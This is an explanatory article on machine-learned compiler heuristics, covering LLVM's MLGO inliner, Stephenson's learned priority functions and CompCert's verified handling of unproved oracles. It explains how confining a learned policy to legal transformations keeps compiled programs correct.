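# Learned compiler heuristics that choose only among semantics-preserving transformations

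## How an optimizing compiler makes decisions

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also tries to make the machine code fast or small. For a large program, it makes many thousands of choices, such as whether to copy a function into the place that calls it or which variables to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these choices by hand, but over the past two decades researchers have replaced some of the rules with machine-learned models. Google has put such models into production, under the name MLGO, in LLVM, the open-source infrastructure behind the Rust compiler and the C and C++ compiler Clang.

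Each model in this design only chooses from a set of options. Conventional compiler code determines which options are legal and applies the chosen one to the program, so a bad choice should make the program slower or larger but not incorrect.

### One function, from source to machine code

Take two small C functions, the second of which calls the first:

```c
static int price(int n, int member) {
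  if (member) return n * 4;
  return n * 5;
}

int total(int n) {
  return price(n, 1) + 7;
}
```

A front end reads the C and produces an intermediate representation (IR), the internal form of the program that the compiler analyses and rewrites. A series of passes then works on the IR, each pass being one stage that analyses or transforms it. Last, a back end turns the IR into machine code for a particular kind of processor. In LLVM's IR, `total` starts out roughly like this:

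```
define i32 @total(i32 %n) {
  %p = call i32 @price(i32 %n, i32 1)
  %t = add nsw i32 %p, 7
  ret i32 %t
}
```

This resembles assembly language for an imaginary machine with unlimited storage slots. Names that begin with % are values, and `i32` means a 32-bit integer. The flag `nsw` ("no signed wrap") carries over a C rule about overflow, discussed below. Clang's real output is clumsier because it first puts every variable in memory, which a later pass cleans up. *How Clang Compiles a Function*, on John Regehr's blog, explains an example line by line.

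Now the passes run. One of them copies the body of `price` into `total`. The next can see that `member` is always 1 here, so it puts the constant in place of the variable. The test `if (1)` always succeeds, which makes the multiplication by five unreachable, and another pass deletes it. What remains is a multiplication by four, which LLVM writes as a shift by two binary places, and an addition:

```
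define i32 @total(i32 %n) {
  %p = shl nsw i32 %n, 2
  %t = add nsw i32 %p, 7
  ret i32 %t
}
```

On an ordinary desktop processor the back end can do all of this arithmetic in one instruction:

```
lea eax, [4*rdi + 7]
ret
```

The call, the test and half of `price` are gone. Passes can also find optimizations that few programmers would think to write by hand. *How LLVM Optimizes a Function*, the sequel on the same blog, gives the example of a loop that checks whether an array is sorted by comparing each element with the next. One pass detects that the "next" element in one iteration is the "current" element in the following one, and keeps the value instead of reading it again, which halves the number of memory reads.

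### Inlining, register allocation and phase ordering

Inlining, the step that copied `price` into `total`, replaces a function call with a copy of the called function's body. The location of the call is the call site, the function that contains it is the caller, and the function called is the callee. Avoiding the call itself is now the smaller part of the benefit; the larger part is that the compiler can simplify the copy to suit the caller. *Inlining* (Godbolt, 2025) gives the example of a helper that can change a letter to upper or lower case. Once the compiler has inlined it into a routine that only needs upper case, it removes the lower-case code. Inlining can also make the program larger. If forty call sites each receive a copy of a 200-byte function, the program may grow by nearly 8,000 bytes, and the copies compete for space in the small, fast memory where the processor holds the code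 it is running.

During register allocation, the compiler decides which values to keep in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor that its instructions work on directly. If there are two registers and three values are in use at once, the compiler has to keep one value in memory, so it adds an instruction to store it there and another to load it back when the program needs it. Compiler engineers call this spilling. Spilling a value that a loop reads a million times may make the program execute a million loads, compared with one load for a value it reads once, after the loop.

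Phase ordering is the choice of which passes to run and in what order. In `total`, a pass that only replaces variables with known constants has nothing to do before inlining but plenty to do afterwards. *Automating the Construction of Compiler Heuristics Using Machine Learning* (Stephenson, 2006) traces the same chain through a longer function and adds that early steps can also hurt later ones, because inlining puts more variables in one function, which leads to more spilling. Passes can also undo each other's work. Near the end of the pipeline that Regehr's blog follows, two passes switch the same loop back and forth between two forms several times. Running passes in an unusual order should be safe in LLVM, since the IR keeps the same format and meaning throughout. CompilerGym, a toolkit for training learning systems on compiler tasks, relies on being able to reorder passes in this way.

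### Why compilers guess

A program with 100 call sites, and two choices at each, can be inlined in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways. A compiler cannot try them all, and there is no known shortcut to finding the best one. Shyamsunder (2026) points out in *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* that inlining is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, even in a simplified version where inlining each call site adds a fixed amount of code and brings a fixed benefit. The knapsack problem is to choose which items to pack into a bag of limited capacity so that their total value is highest. Real inlining is harder because each decision changes how much code later ones add and how much benefit they bring.

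Knapsack is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance exactly without the running time growing extremely fast as the instances get larger. Optimal register allocation is also NP-hard, and so is instruction scheduling, the choice of the order in which a processor receives its instructions. In a scheduling example from Stephenson, four lines of C, each adding a number to one element of an array, become twelve instructions. These have 479,001,600 possible orders, of which 369,600 produce every value before it is used. On a simple model processor, these legal orders take from 12 to 20 clock cycles, and only about a fifth of them take 12.

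Compilers use heuristics, which are rules that usually find a good answer quickly but don't guarantee the best one. LLVM's hand-written inlining heuristic, which Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *MLGO*, estimates the cost of the callee's code after inlining, with a discount for whatever later passes would simplify away. It compares that cost with a threshold that depends on factors such as how often the call runs and whether the programmer marked the function `inline`. Some kinds of callee also get a bonus that makes inlining more likely.

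The numbers in such a rule come mostly from experience and trial and error, according to *Machine Learning in Compiler Optimisation* (Wang and O'Boyle, 2018), which says that tuning a rule of this kind takes months or years of effort for a single processor architecture. The results can be brittle. Godbolt recalls that one extra newline in a function definition noticeably slowed Linux because of how GCC, the other big open-source C compiler, estimated the cost of some embedded assembly code when deciding what to inline.

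Compiler heuristics rarely come with guarantees about the quality of their decisions. Shyamsunder proves that a simplified inliner, whose cost model counts only the delay from crowding the processor's instruction cache, keeps that delay within 2.5 times the minimum possible. This bound is loose and covers only a small model, but production inliners lack even a guarantee this weak.

### Learning the rule by trial and error

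Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer tries to find a rule by trial and error, as people do, but on a larger scale. It suits inlining because nobody can say what the best decision would have been for a given call site. At each step the learner observes a state, which here is the call site and the program's current call graph. It then takes an action, which is to inline or not, and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. When the aim is a small program, the reward is the number of bytes saved. If inlining makes the caller 30 bytes longer but lets the compiler delete a 50-byte callee that nothing else calls, the reward is 20. If other call sites still need the callee, the compiler must keep it, and the reward is minus 30. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and training adjusts it over many compilations to raise the total reward. In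 MLGO the policy is a neural network. The hand-written heuristic was also a policy, in the wider sense of a rule that picks one of the options the compiler offers.

This reward counts bytes and does not measure whether the program still works, so on its own it would favour an empty program over any other. A learned inliner cannot reduce a working program to an empty one, because it can only inline a call or leave it alone, and both should preserve the program's meaning.

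### What must not change

That requirement is called semantics preservation, or refinement: the transformed program shows only behaviours that the original program allowed. Behaviour here means what an outsider can observe, chiefly the program's input and output and whether and how it ends. The compiler may change anything else. For example, the C standard's "as-if" rule, which Svoboda explains in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, lets it reorder two assignments if the observable behaviour stays the same. The manual for CompCert, a C compiler whose optimizations have a machine-checked proof of semantics preservation, explicitly excludes execution time and memory use from observable behaviour. Without that exclusion a compiler could not speed up a program, but it also means that an inlining decision that doubles a program's running time still preserves semantics.

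The optimized `total` meets the requirement for every `n` small enough that the arithmetic fits into 32 bits. For larger values, there is no defined meaning to preserve, because signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C. This means that the language assigns no meaning to the operation, and the compiler may assume it never happens. Svoboda describes a well-known trap in which a programmer tries to guard against overflow by writing `if (x + 1 > x)`. Only an overflow could make that condition false, so the compiler may treat it as always true and remove the test. The program can then behave differently after optimization, even though the compiler has preserved its semantics in the strict sense.

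C has many such gaps, partly because processors once handled corner cases differently and partly because checking for errors while a program runs slows it down. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) counts 221 entries in the current standard's list of undefined behaviours, and 45 items for which the C committee had voted by August 2026 to remove the undefined behaviour in the next version. Exploiting undefined behaviour seems to make programs only slightly faster. In *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, Popescu and Lopes modified LLVM to stop exploiting it, one category at a time, and found minimal differences in speed across 24 programs.

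Within those limits, users want correctness first. Stephenson writes that they trust "above all else" that the compiler's output represents their program. Slowness is easy to measure, but a miscompilation, a compiler error that makes a program behave differently from its source, may be hard to trace because the programmer will look for the fault in source code that has none. According to CompCert's manual, this is a minor worry for everyday software, because the program's own bugs far outnumber the compiler's. It is a serious worry for software on which lives depend, because a proof that the source code is safe is worth little if the compiler then changes what the code does. CompCert is meant for such software, and its users give up some speed. On 64-bit ARM processors, its output runs at about 90 percent of the speed of code from GCC at the lowest of GCC's main optimization levels.

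Hand-written heuristics have always been guesses made within these limits, and compiler writers have tended to keep them separate from the code that ensures correctness. A neural network trained on millions of examples may produce better guesses, but engineers can't interpret its decisions as easily as they can a hand-written threshold. The question is what can and cannot go wrong when such a network makes the decisions.

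## Separating what is legal from what is profitable

How much can go wrong depends on how much of the compiler the model replaces. In *Meta Optimization* (2003), Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues let a learning system rewrite only one formula in a large research compiler. The formula was what they call a priority function, which scores each option, and the compiler prefers the options with the highest scores. They thought it might be possible to let the system change the surrounding algorithm too, but left it alone, partly to keep the search small and partly because the algorithm "ensures optimization legality".

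A transformation is legal at a given place in a given program if it preserves semantics there. A legal transformation is profitable if it makes the program faster, smaller or otherwise better. The mechanism is the conventional compiler code that handles legality and carries out the choice, so the policy only has to predict which legal option is the most profitable. A confined heuristic is a learned policy whose output can only select among options that the mechanism treats as legal.

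### Learning a single formula

One of the formulas that the team replaced controls how the compiler deals with branches. Processors guess which way a branch will go, and they lose time when they guess wrong. Some can instead execute the instructions on both sides of the branch and discard the results from the wrong side. To use this ability, the compiler merges several paths through the code into one region, a hyperblock. If it merges too few paths, the processor keeps losing time on wrong guesses. If it merges too many, the processor spends its capacity on instructions whose results it will throw away. The hand-written formula for scoring a path was:

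priority = r × h × (2.1 − d − o)

Here r is the probability that the path runs, which the compiler takes from a trial run. The factor h is 0.25 if the path contains a pointer access, a function call or anything else that hinders later optimizations, and 1 otherwise. The term d is the length of the path's longest chain of dependent instructions, and o is its number of instructions, each divided by the largest value among the candidate paths.

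The learning method, genetic programming, imitates evolution. The system started with 400 formulas: the hand-written one and 399 random combinations of arithmetic and measurements of the path. It compiled training programs with the formulas, timed the results on a simulated processor, combined parts of the formulas that had produced the fastest programs, and repeated this for 50 generations. With the best general-purpose formula, the twelve training programs ran on average 44 percent faster than with the hand-written one on the training data, and 25 percent faster on new data. Twelve other programs, not used in training, ran 9 percent faster on average, although three became slightly slower.

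The drop from 25 to 9 percent suggests that part of the gain was specific to the training programs. The experiment also shows that one can search freely when only the score can change. When Stephenson and colleagues trained a formula for one program at a time, the first batch of random formulas often contained at least one that beat the hand-written formula. A random scoring formula should be harmless, unlike random code in the part of a compiler that checks legality, because the compiler uses the score only to decide which paths to merge first.

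Stephenson turned this into a general argument in a section of the 2006 thesis titled "Correctness v. Policy". Stephenson pictures all conceivable outcomes of an optimization as points in a large circle. The compiler first finds a smaller circle containing only the outcomes that preserve the program's meaning, and the policy then picks one point in it, so any policy yields correct code, however a machine came up with it. Stephenson thinks this division of labour also suits people. Engineers usually know what makes a transformation legal, and where they don't, they can be cautious and offer fewer options. Knowing what makes code fast is harder, because speed depends on more factors than anyone can keep in mind.

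According to the thesis, compiler writers already tend to keep legality and profitability apart. But Leroy (2009) writes in *A formally verified compiler back-end* that the aspects that matter for correctness and those that matter for performance are "inextricably mixed" in the compiler literature, and that one aim of the work on CompCert was to distinguish them clearly. Both may be right, since Stephenson chose optimizations in which a scoring formula was already separate. Engineers who want to add a model to another part of a compiler may first have to separate the two themselves.

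### Twelve instructions, 369,600 legal orders

Stephenson's scheduling example, with its four lines of C and twelve instructions, is a good place to watch the split at work. Each line becomes a load from memory, an addition and a store back to memory. These three instructions must stay in that order, but instructions from different lines can mix freely. A legal order is therefore one that keeps each of the four chains in sequence. Of all the ways to order twelve instructions, one in 3! = 6 has a given chain in the right sequence, which explains the number of legal orders:

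12! / (3!)⁴ = 479,001,600 / 1,296 = 369,600

The rows of the thesis's table add up to the same number. (The total printed below them, 379,600, is a slip.)

List scheduling, a common method, builds the order one instruction at a time. The compiler keeps a list of ready instructions, those whose dependencies all have a place in the order already. At first, these are the four loads. Once the compiler has placed a load, the addition that needs it joins the list. A priority function scores the instructions on the list, and the compiler places the one with the highest score next.

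A common score for an instruction is the total delay along the rest of its chain. On the simple processor in the example, each result takes two cycles to become available, so a load scores four, an addition two and a store zero. The compiler therefore places all the loads first, then the additions, then the stores. Each instruction's input is ready by the time the processor reaches it, and the 12 instructions take 12 cycles.

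Suppose someone gets the sign wrong, so the lowest score goes first. After the first load, the compiler places the addition that depends on it, then the store, and then the next load. The processor now waits twice in every chain, for one cycle each time, and the program takes 20 cycles. No legal order is slower, and only 24 are this slow, one for each way of ordering four complete chains. The program still computes the same sums. No priority function can put an addition before its load, because the addition joins the list only after the compiler has placed the load. As Stephenson points out, even a random choice from the list gives a legal order.

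It is less clear how much the policy matters for speed. The thesis's table lists 75,488 of the legal orders, the fifth mentioned earlier, as taking 12 cycles. This looks too high for the processor in the text. An order takes 12 cycles, with no waiting, only if no two neighbouring instructions come from the same chain, and only 41,304 orders, about one in nine, meet that condition. In a random legal order, an instruction has a 2 in 11 chance of coming from the same chain as the one before it. There are 11 such pairs, so on average the processor waits twice and takes 14 cycles.

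### The guarantee as a theorem

The exact guarantee needs a slightly sharper definition of refinement than the one given earlier. Leroy adds that the new program must have a defined meaning whenever the original does, and places no requirement on it otherwise. Requiring identical behaviour would be too strict, because C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates some expressions, and the compiler has to choose one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result is never used, even if it would have divided by zero, which gives a defined meaning to a program that had none.

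The notation t ⊑ s means that t refines s. Every program refines itself, so the relation is reflexive. It is also transitive, because if u ⊑ t and t ⊑ s, then anything u can do, t can do, and so can s, which means u ⊑ s.

Let L(s) be the set of programs that the mechanism allows as the next version of s. A policy π picks one of them. L(s) includes s itself, so the policy can always leave the program unchanged. Starting from s₀, the compiler produces s₁ = π(s₀), then s₂ = π(s₁), and so on, until it stops at sₙ.

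Theorem: if every program in L(s) refines s, for every s, then sₙ ⊑ s₀ for every policy that always picks from L.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps, the output is s₀, and s₀ ⊑ s₀ because refinement is reflexive. Suppose that sₖ ⊑ s₀ after k steps. The policy picks sₖ₊₁ from L(sₖ), so sₖ₊₁ ⊑ sₖ. By transitivity, sₖ₊₁ ⊑ s₀.

The proof does not depend on how the policy works. The policy can be a neural network, a random choice or an adversary trying to make the program slow, and it can take earlier steps or the time of day into account. The theorem is easy to prove because its premises assume the difficult parts, and these premises can fail in a real compiler.

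The most important premise is that every option in the legal set refines the program. The set doesn't have to be complete, since leaving out a legal option can only hurt performance. Stephenson and colleagues seem to have run into a failure of this premise in 2003. They left the image compressor cjpeg out of their experiments because it did not run properly when compiled with some priority functions, and they remarked in a footnote that their system could also uncover bugs. A score cannot break a program if the premises hold, so the fault was presumably in the compiler, which either offered an illegal option or carried out a legal one incorrectly. A learned policy can expose such bugs because it leads the compiler to combinations of choices that the hand-written rule never made.

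Applying the theorem to a compiler also requires assuming that the compiler performs the chosen transformation correctly. The theorem's options are finished programs, but a compiler's option is only a label, such as "inline call 17", and some code has to edit the IR to carry it out. If that code mixes up two variables while copying the function's body, the resulting program is wrong even though inlining the call was legal.

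The compiler must also use the model's output only to choose among the options. If there are six options and the model outputs "nine", the compiler has to detect the error before it reads past the end of its list. The model must have no other way to affect the compiler, such as overwriting the memory that holds the program.

Finally, the process has to end. If a function calls itself, inlining that call produces another copy of the call, so a policy that inlines every call will keep the compiler running forever. Every step is legal, but the compiler never outputs a program.

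The trusted base is all the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. A confined heuristic keeps the model out of the trusted base but leaves everything else in it. MLGO relies on the same separation in LLVM, where the trusted base is very large and most of it has not been proved correct.

### Two kinds of proof in CompCert

In CompCert, a computer has checked most of this reasoning. Its developers wrote most of the compiler in the language of Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The heuristics are hand-written code without a proof. But the proofs don't depend on how good the heuristics' decisions are, so they should also cover a learned model that replaced them. CompCert treats heuristics in two ways, depending on the optimization.

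For inlining, the proof holds for every choice that the heuristic could make. The heuristic appears in CompCert's *Module Inlining* as a single line:

```
Parameter should_inline: inlining_info -> ident -> function -> bool.
```

`Parameter` declares `should_inline` without defining it. The rest of the line gives only its type: the heuristic takes some information about the program, a function's name and the function's body, and returns true or false. The final theorem in CompCert's *Module Inliningproof* relates the program's behaviour before and after inlining, and it contains no condition on `should_inline`.

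The proof of that theorem uses simulation, a technique Leroy explains in general form. It pairs states of the original program with states of the new one. Whenever the original takes a step, the new program must be able to reach a matching state with the same input and output along the way. Some steps of the original have no counterpart because the optimization removed them. If the original could take such steps endlessly, it might run forever while the new program was stuck. To rule this out, the proof assigns each state a measure that falls with every unmatched step and cannot fall forever.

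The code around the heuristic ensures the conditions that the proof needs. The heuristic only marks functions as eligible for inlining, and CompCert puts these in a table. A lemma in CompCert's *Module Inliningspec* guarantees that each name in the table leads to the program's own definition of that function, so no answer from the heuristic can make the compiler insert the wrong body. The compiler leaves calls through function pointers unchanged. While it expands a function's body, it removes that function from the table, so the table shrinks with each level of nesting and inlining must end. Inlining also increases the stack memory the caller needs, and if this becomes too large for the compiler to compute addresses correctly, compilation stops with an error.

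A bad heuristic can therefore make compilation fail or take far too long, as well as slow the program down. For example, if each function in a chain of thirty calls the next one twice, and the heuristic approves all of them for inlining, the first function ends up with 2²⁹ copies of the last, which is more than 500 million. Neither outcome contradicts the theorem. By Leroy's definition, a verified compiler must never silently produce incorrect code, so even a useless compiler that rejects every program would qualify.

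For register allocation, CompCert lets unproved code propose a complete answer, then checks it. In the version that Leroy describes, the compiler builds a graph in which each node is a value and an edge joins two values that need separate places. A valid colouring gives each node a register or stack slot as its colour, so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The compiler also records affinities, which are pairs of values where the program copies one into the other, so that sharing a register would make the copy unnecessary. Ignoring an affinity only makes the program slower, but ignoring an edge can break it. An unproved program finds the colouring, and a simple checker with a machine-checked proof confirms that it is valid. Leroy remarks that checking a colouring is much easier than proving that the method for finding it is correct.

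The design in CompCert's *Module Allocation* gives the allocator more freedom by letting it return a whole rewritten function, including the instructions that move values between registers and memory. The checker first confirms that the new function has the same structure as the old one, apart from these moves and computations whose results nobody uses. It then works backwards through the code, keeping a set of equations for where each value has to be. Suppose an addition needs n and p, and the allocator has put both in register 3. Before the addition, the equations are "n = register 3" and "p = register 3". The previous instruction computes p and writes it to register 3, which satisfies the equation for p but overwrites n, whose equation still has to hold. The checker therefore rejects the allocation, and compilation fails with an error message.

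Translation validation checks after each run that the compiler's output preserves the meaning of its input. Leroy proves that combining a verified checker with any compiler gives a verified compiler, because the combination returns only code that the checker has accepted. In this sense the guarantee is as strong as for inlining. However, the checker has to reject some correct translations, because whether two programs have the same meaning is undecidable in general. If it rejects the result of an optional optimization, the compiler could keep the old version of the code, but CompCert has no such fallback for register allocation.

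Only the inlining heuristic is a confined heuristic as defined above. The allocator can propose invalid output, and the compiler stays safe by rejecting it. If a badly trained network replaced the inlining heuristic, the programs would usually be slow or bloated. A badly trained allocator that wrote whole functions would mostly produce error messages.

Both proofs cover a single pass, but CompCert's *Module Compiler* combines proofs that each pass preserves semantics. Leroy shows that verified passes combine into a verified compiler, again because refinement is transitive.

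The weakest point is the boundary between the proved code and the heuristics, which the CompCert literature calls oracles. Boulmé (2018), in *What is the Foreign Function Interface of the Coq Programming Language?*, warns that CompCert calls its oracles through an unsafe interface. Coq treats `should_inline` as a mathematical function, which always gives the same answer to the same question, but the real heuristic is a piece of OCaml code, and nothing forces it to behave like that. A model that picks its answers at random would not. Boulmé and Vandendorpe (2019), in *Embedding Untrusted Imperative ML Oracles into Coq Verified Code*, propose a remedy in which the proofs rely only on an oracle's results, with verified checks where necessary. ("ML" in the title is the family of programming languages to which OCaml belongs.)

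### What the model's answer looks like

The form of a model's output partly determines whether it can do anything other than choose among legal options. If the output is a yes-or-no answer and the compiler queries the model only when both answers are legal, every possible output is legal. Inlining decisions usually have this yes-or-no form.

A model can also pick an item from a list. MIT CSAIL's *Meta Optimization*, a summary of the project that began with priority functions, mentions a classifier as the project's other approach. Stephenson used classifiers for loop unrolling, in which the compiler writes out several copies of a loop's body in a row so that the processor can do more work in parallel. The model chose the number of copies. Stephenson trained it on more than 2,500 loops, after finding the best number for each by trying them all. A set of scientific programs ran 9 percent faster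 on average than with a widely used hand-written rule. Lists are harder to handle when the legal options change from one step to the next, because a neural network typically has a fixed number of outputs. The compiler then needs something like an action mask, which marks the legal options at each step.

A ranking score, such as a priority function, avoids that problem. The compiler scores each legal option separately, however many there are, and takes the best. The score can be any number, but it must be a number. Stephenson and colleagues defined division by zero as zero, which removes one way a formula could fail to produce one. But the square root of a negative number usually gives a special value called "not a number", which is neither larger nor smaller than any other value. If a compiler written in C++ uses the standard sorting routine on its options and one of the scores has this value,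 the compiler itself has undefined behaviour.

Numeric estimates are the hardest learned outputs to confine to questions of profitability. In *Profile Guided Optimization without Profiles*, Rotem and Cummins (2021) trained a model to predict how likely a program is to take each branch. Compilers can get these probabilities from recordings of earlier runs, but recordings take a lot of work to collect and go out of date. The model was trained on a large collection of programs that had recordings, so the compiler can use its predictions for programs that have none.

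This model supplies branch probabilities that other parts of the compiler can use in their decisions, but it selects nothing itself. The theorem still applies if one treats the model and all the rules that use its probabilities as a single policy, but then someone has to make sure that each rule uses them only to judge profitability. If a pass deleted a branch because its predicted probability was zero, a wrong estimate would cause a miscompilation. The same would be true of a recorded probability, since a branch never taken in a trial run may still be taken later. A compiler that already treats recorded probabilities as hints can treat predicted ones the same way.

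## Learned inlining decisions in LLVM

MLGO uses a neural network for one decision in LLVM's inliner and leaves the rest of the inliner unchanged. Trofin and colleagues' first guideline is "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code", an idea they credit to Stephenson's thesis. They believed that none of the academic work on learned heuristics had reached production compilers, and they chose inlining as a pilot project to find out why. They trained for size first because they could measure a program's size exactly, whereas running times vary between runs.

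The hand-written inliner uses several heuristics. MLGO replaces only the one that decides whether to inline a particular call. The others determine the order in which the inliner visits call sites, and which clean-up passes run on a changed function and when.

### One call site, step by step

LLVM compiles code in modules, each typically made from one source file. Within a module, the inliner works up the call graph, so it normally processes a function's callees before the function itself. After the inliner finishes with a function, LLVM runs the clean-up passes on it, and callers then inline the simplified version.

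At each call site, LLVM first handles the cases that leave nothing for a model to decide. In LLVM's *MLInlineAdvisor.cpp*, the file that connects the inliner to the model, the steps came in this order at the end of 2025:

1. If the program can never reach the call, LLVM leaves it alone.
2. If the programmer has forbidden inlining here, or the function is calling itself, LLVM leaves the call alone.
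3. If the module has already grown too much, LLVM inlines the call only if the programmer has demanded it.
4. LLVM checks whether it can inline the call correctly. If not, it leaves the call alone.
5. If the programmer has demanded inlining, LLVM inlines the call.
6. In all remaining cases, LLVM measures the call site, runs the network on the measurements and follows its answer.

The second step stops the compiler from endlessly inlining a function into itself. Two functions that call each other would get past that step, but the growth limit in the third step stops the compiler from inlining them endlessly too. The fourth step is the legality check, and the network runs only if the call passes it.

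Processing the whole call graph at every call site would take too long, so Trofin and colleagues reduced the network's input to 11 numbers. The table lists these numbers for the call from `total` to `price` in the C example at the start, assuming that the module contains nothing else and that no earlier pass has simplified `price`. A basic block is a run of instructions that always execute together and in order.

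| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Basic blocks in the caller | 1 |
| Blocks in the caller that a conditional branch leads to | 0 |
| Users of the caller (plus one if other modules can call it) | 1 |
| Basic blocks in the callee | 3 |
| Blocks in the callee that a conditional branch leads to | 2 |
| Users of the callee (plus one if other modules can call it) | 1 |
| Height of the call site: the longest chain of calls below the caller | 1 |
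| Estimated cost of the callee's code after inlining | low |
| Constant arguments in the call | 1 |
| Functions in the module | 2 |
| Calls in the module | 1 |

None of these numbers encodes the fact that `price` multiplies anything, or that the constant argument determines the result of its test. The network gets that information only through the hand-written heuristic's cost estimate, which accounts for later simplifications, so it still relies on a good deal of hand-written analysis. The network has learned how to weigh this estimate against the other ten numbers.

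The network is small. One version has two hidden layers, with 40 and 20 units. It outputs a single integer, and LLVM treats zero as no and any other value as yes. Even an unexpected output, such as nine, would only make LLVM inline a call that is legal to inline at this point. The compiled model consists essentially of loops that multiply matrices of fixed sizes. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, affect the results of these multiplications but should not affect where in memory the loops write them. This is how MLGO meets the requirement that the model have no other way to influence the compiler.

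When a call is selected for inlining, LLVM's ordinary inliner copies the callee's body into the caller, using the same code as for the hand-written heuristic. If inlining fails, LLVM keeps the call and restores the measurements it had saved for the caller.

### Learning from the size of a whole module

Trofin and colleagues write the reward for inlining a call, the number of bytes saved, as

reward = S(caller before) − S(caller after) + S(callee)

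where S is the size of a function in machine code, and the last term counts only if the compiler can then delete the callee. Leaving the call alone earns a reward of zero.

The formula defines the goal, but the training system can't compute it, because the inliner works on IR and the back end produces machine code only much later. By then the caller may have changed again, because the inliner may have copied other functions into it or copied it into its own callers. Trofin and colleagues instead train on the total over the whole module, which is much easier to get. It is the difference between the module's size when compiled with inlining and its size when compiled without.

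The drawback is that a module with 400 call sites yields one number for 400 decisions, with no sign of which ones helped. Their main training method, policy gradient, handles this statistically. During training the network outputs a probability of inlining each call, and the system makes the decision at random with that probability. After compiling n modules, it adjusts the weights θ:

θ ← θ + α · (1/n) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − B) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

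Here Rᵢ is the total number of bytes saved in compilation i, B is a baseline, and α sets the size of the adjustment. π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability the network assigned to its decision at step t, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that decision more likely. The baseline can be what the hand-written heuristic saves on the same module. If the heuristic saves 10 kilobytes and the network saves 12, the update makes every decision in that compilation more likely, including the bad ones. If the network saves only 9, the update makes every decision less likely. Decisions that usually help will occur more often in the better compilations, so mistakes in individual updates tend to cancel out over many compilations.

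Without a separate reward for each decision, training needs more data and may produce a worse policy. The training algorithm used, Proximal Policy Optimization, refines this basic method. It often relies on a second network to predict the remaining reward from the current state, but the 11 features contain too little information about the rest of the module for this.

Training from random weights would waste many compilations on bad policies, so Trofin and colleagues start with a "warmstart", in which the network learns to imitate LLVM's hand-written heuristic. They record the features and the heuristic's decision at each call site, and use those decisions as training labels. Reinforcement learning then begins from a policy that is already about as good as the heuristic. According to a comment in LLVM's source code, the height of the call site was critical for this imitation.

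The team also tried evolution strategies, a method that doesn't look at individual decisions. It adds random noise to the weights, compiles modules with each altered network, and moves the weights towards the alterations that saved the most:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

F is the total number of bytes saved, εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ sets the strength of the noise. This method is easier to apply to other parts of a compiler because the compiler doesn't have to log its decisions and nobody has to describe the optimization as a sequence of steps with states and actions. However, it uses data much less efficiently, because each compilation gives only a score for one random change to all the weights at once.

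### The 2021 experiment

Trofin and colleagues trained three policies on an internal Google search application with more than 28,000 modules. They compared the size of the finished program's machine code with its size under LLVM's hand-written heuristic at `-Oz`, the setting that aims for the smallest program.

| Training method | Hidden layers | Parallel workers | Training time | Size reduction |
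|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 40, 20 | 100 | about 12 hours | 4.95% |
| Evolution strategies | 40, 20 | 488 | about 60 hours | 3.74% |
| Evolution strategies | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 488 | about 150 hours | 5.94% |

With the same network, policy gradient saved more and used about one twenty-fourth of the computing time (1,200 worker-hours against 29,280). The best result took about 61 times as much computing time as policy gradient. Trofin and colleagues attribute that result to its larger network. This is plausible, but they did not train the larger network with policy gradient, so the table doesn't show which method would save more if both used it. For anyone with limited computing power, the policy gradient result in the first row matters most, since they estimate that one machine with 72 threads could train such a policy in well under a day.

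Savings of 4 to 6 percent are respectable, given that engineers had tuned the hand-written heuristic for years. But these figures come from the search application on which the policies were trained, and another MLGO guideline is that policies should work on unfamiliar code without frequent retraining. The team therefore tested the policies on three other internal applications, on Clang, and on the programs in SPEC 2006, a standard benchmark collection. They report that all three policies reduced size to some extent, with savings of up to 7 percent. The policies ranked in mostly the same order as on the search application.

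They repeated the comparison on the internal applications and Clang four months later, without retraining, after developers had changed both these programs and LLVM. The savings shrank somewhat but remained substantial. Compilers are used for much longer than four months, though, so the experiment doesn't show how long a policy stays useful.

With the network, inlining took 10 percent longer on a large, 33-megabyte module, mostly because of the time needed to measure the features. Since inlining accounts for only 10 to 15 percent of compile time, the whole compilation took about 1 percent longer. Memory use rose by 0.65 percent, and the compiler grew by 115 kilobytes.

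The reward in these experiments does not include speed. Trofin and colleagues also planned to train an inliner for speed, but they expected timing benchmarks to be too slow and too noisy to supply the reward. They proposed estimating the reward from the number of instructions executed and the amount of code that has to fit in the processor's cache at once. As of 2026, LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation still lists inlining only for size.

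### Predictable builds and a limit on growth

People expect a compiler to produce correct code and to give the same output every time it compiles the same input, partly because build systems save time by recompiling only what has changed. Trofin and colleagues therefore rule out training while the compiler is in use. Engineers train the network beforehand, compile it into the compiler as ordinary machine code, and put the result through the usual tests before release. The released compiler must not make the random choices needed for training. Its users don't have to install machine-learning software or add a step to the build.

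The MLGO paper gives two reasons for not simply tuning the thresholds of LLVM's existing inlining heuristic automatically. In the developers' experience, settings that suit one program don't carry over well to another. Tuning also leaves the human-written formula unchanged. MLGO gives up the goal of a policy that people can understand so that it can use more features and combine them in more complex ways.

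A learned policy's bad decisions are harder to repair than those of a hand-written heuristic. If the policy handles a program badly, engineers can add the program to the training data and retrain. If that fails, they can look for a missing feature or try another training method. When a release is due too soon for this, they can go back to an older model, use the hand-written heuristic for the affected module, or put inlining directives in the source code. Trofin and colleagues also suggest training a special policy for that module, but say they had little experience with such emergencies at the time of writing. All of these remedies are safe to try in a hurry because none changes the code that guarantees correctness.

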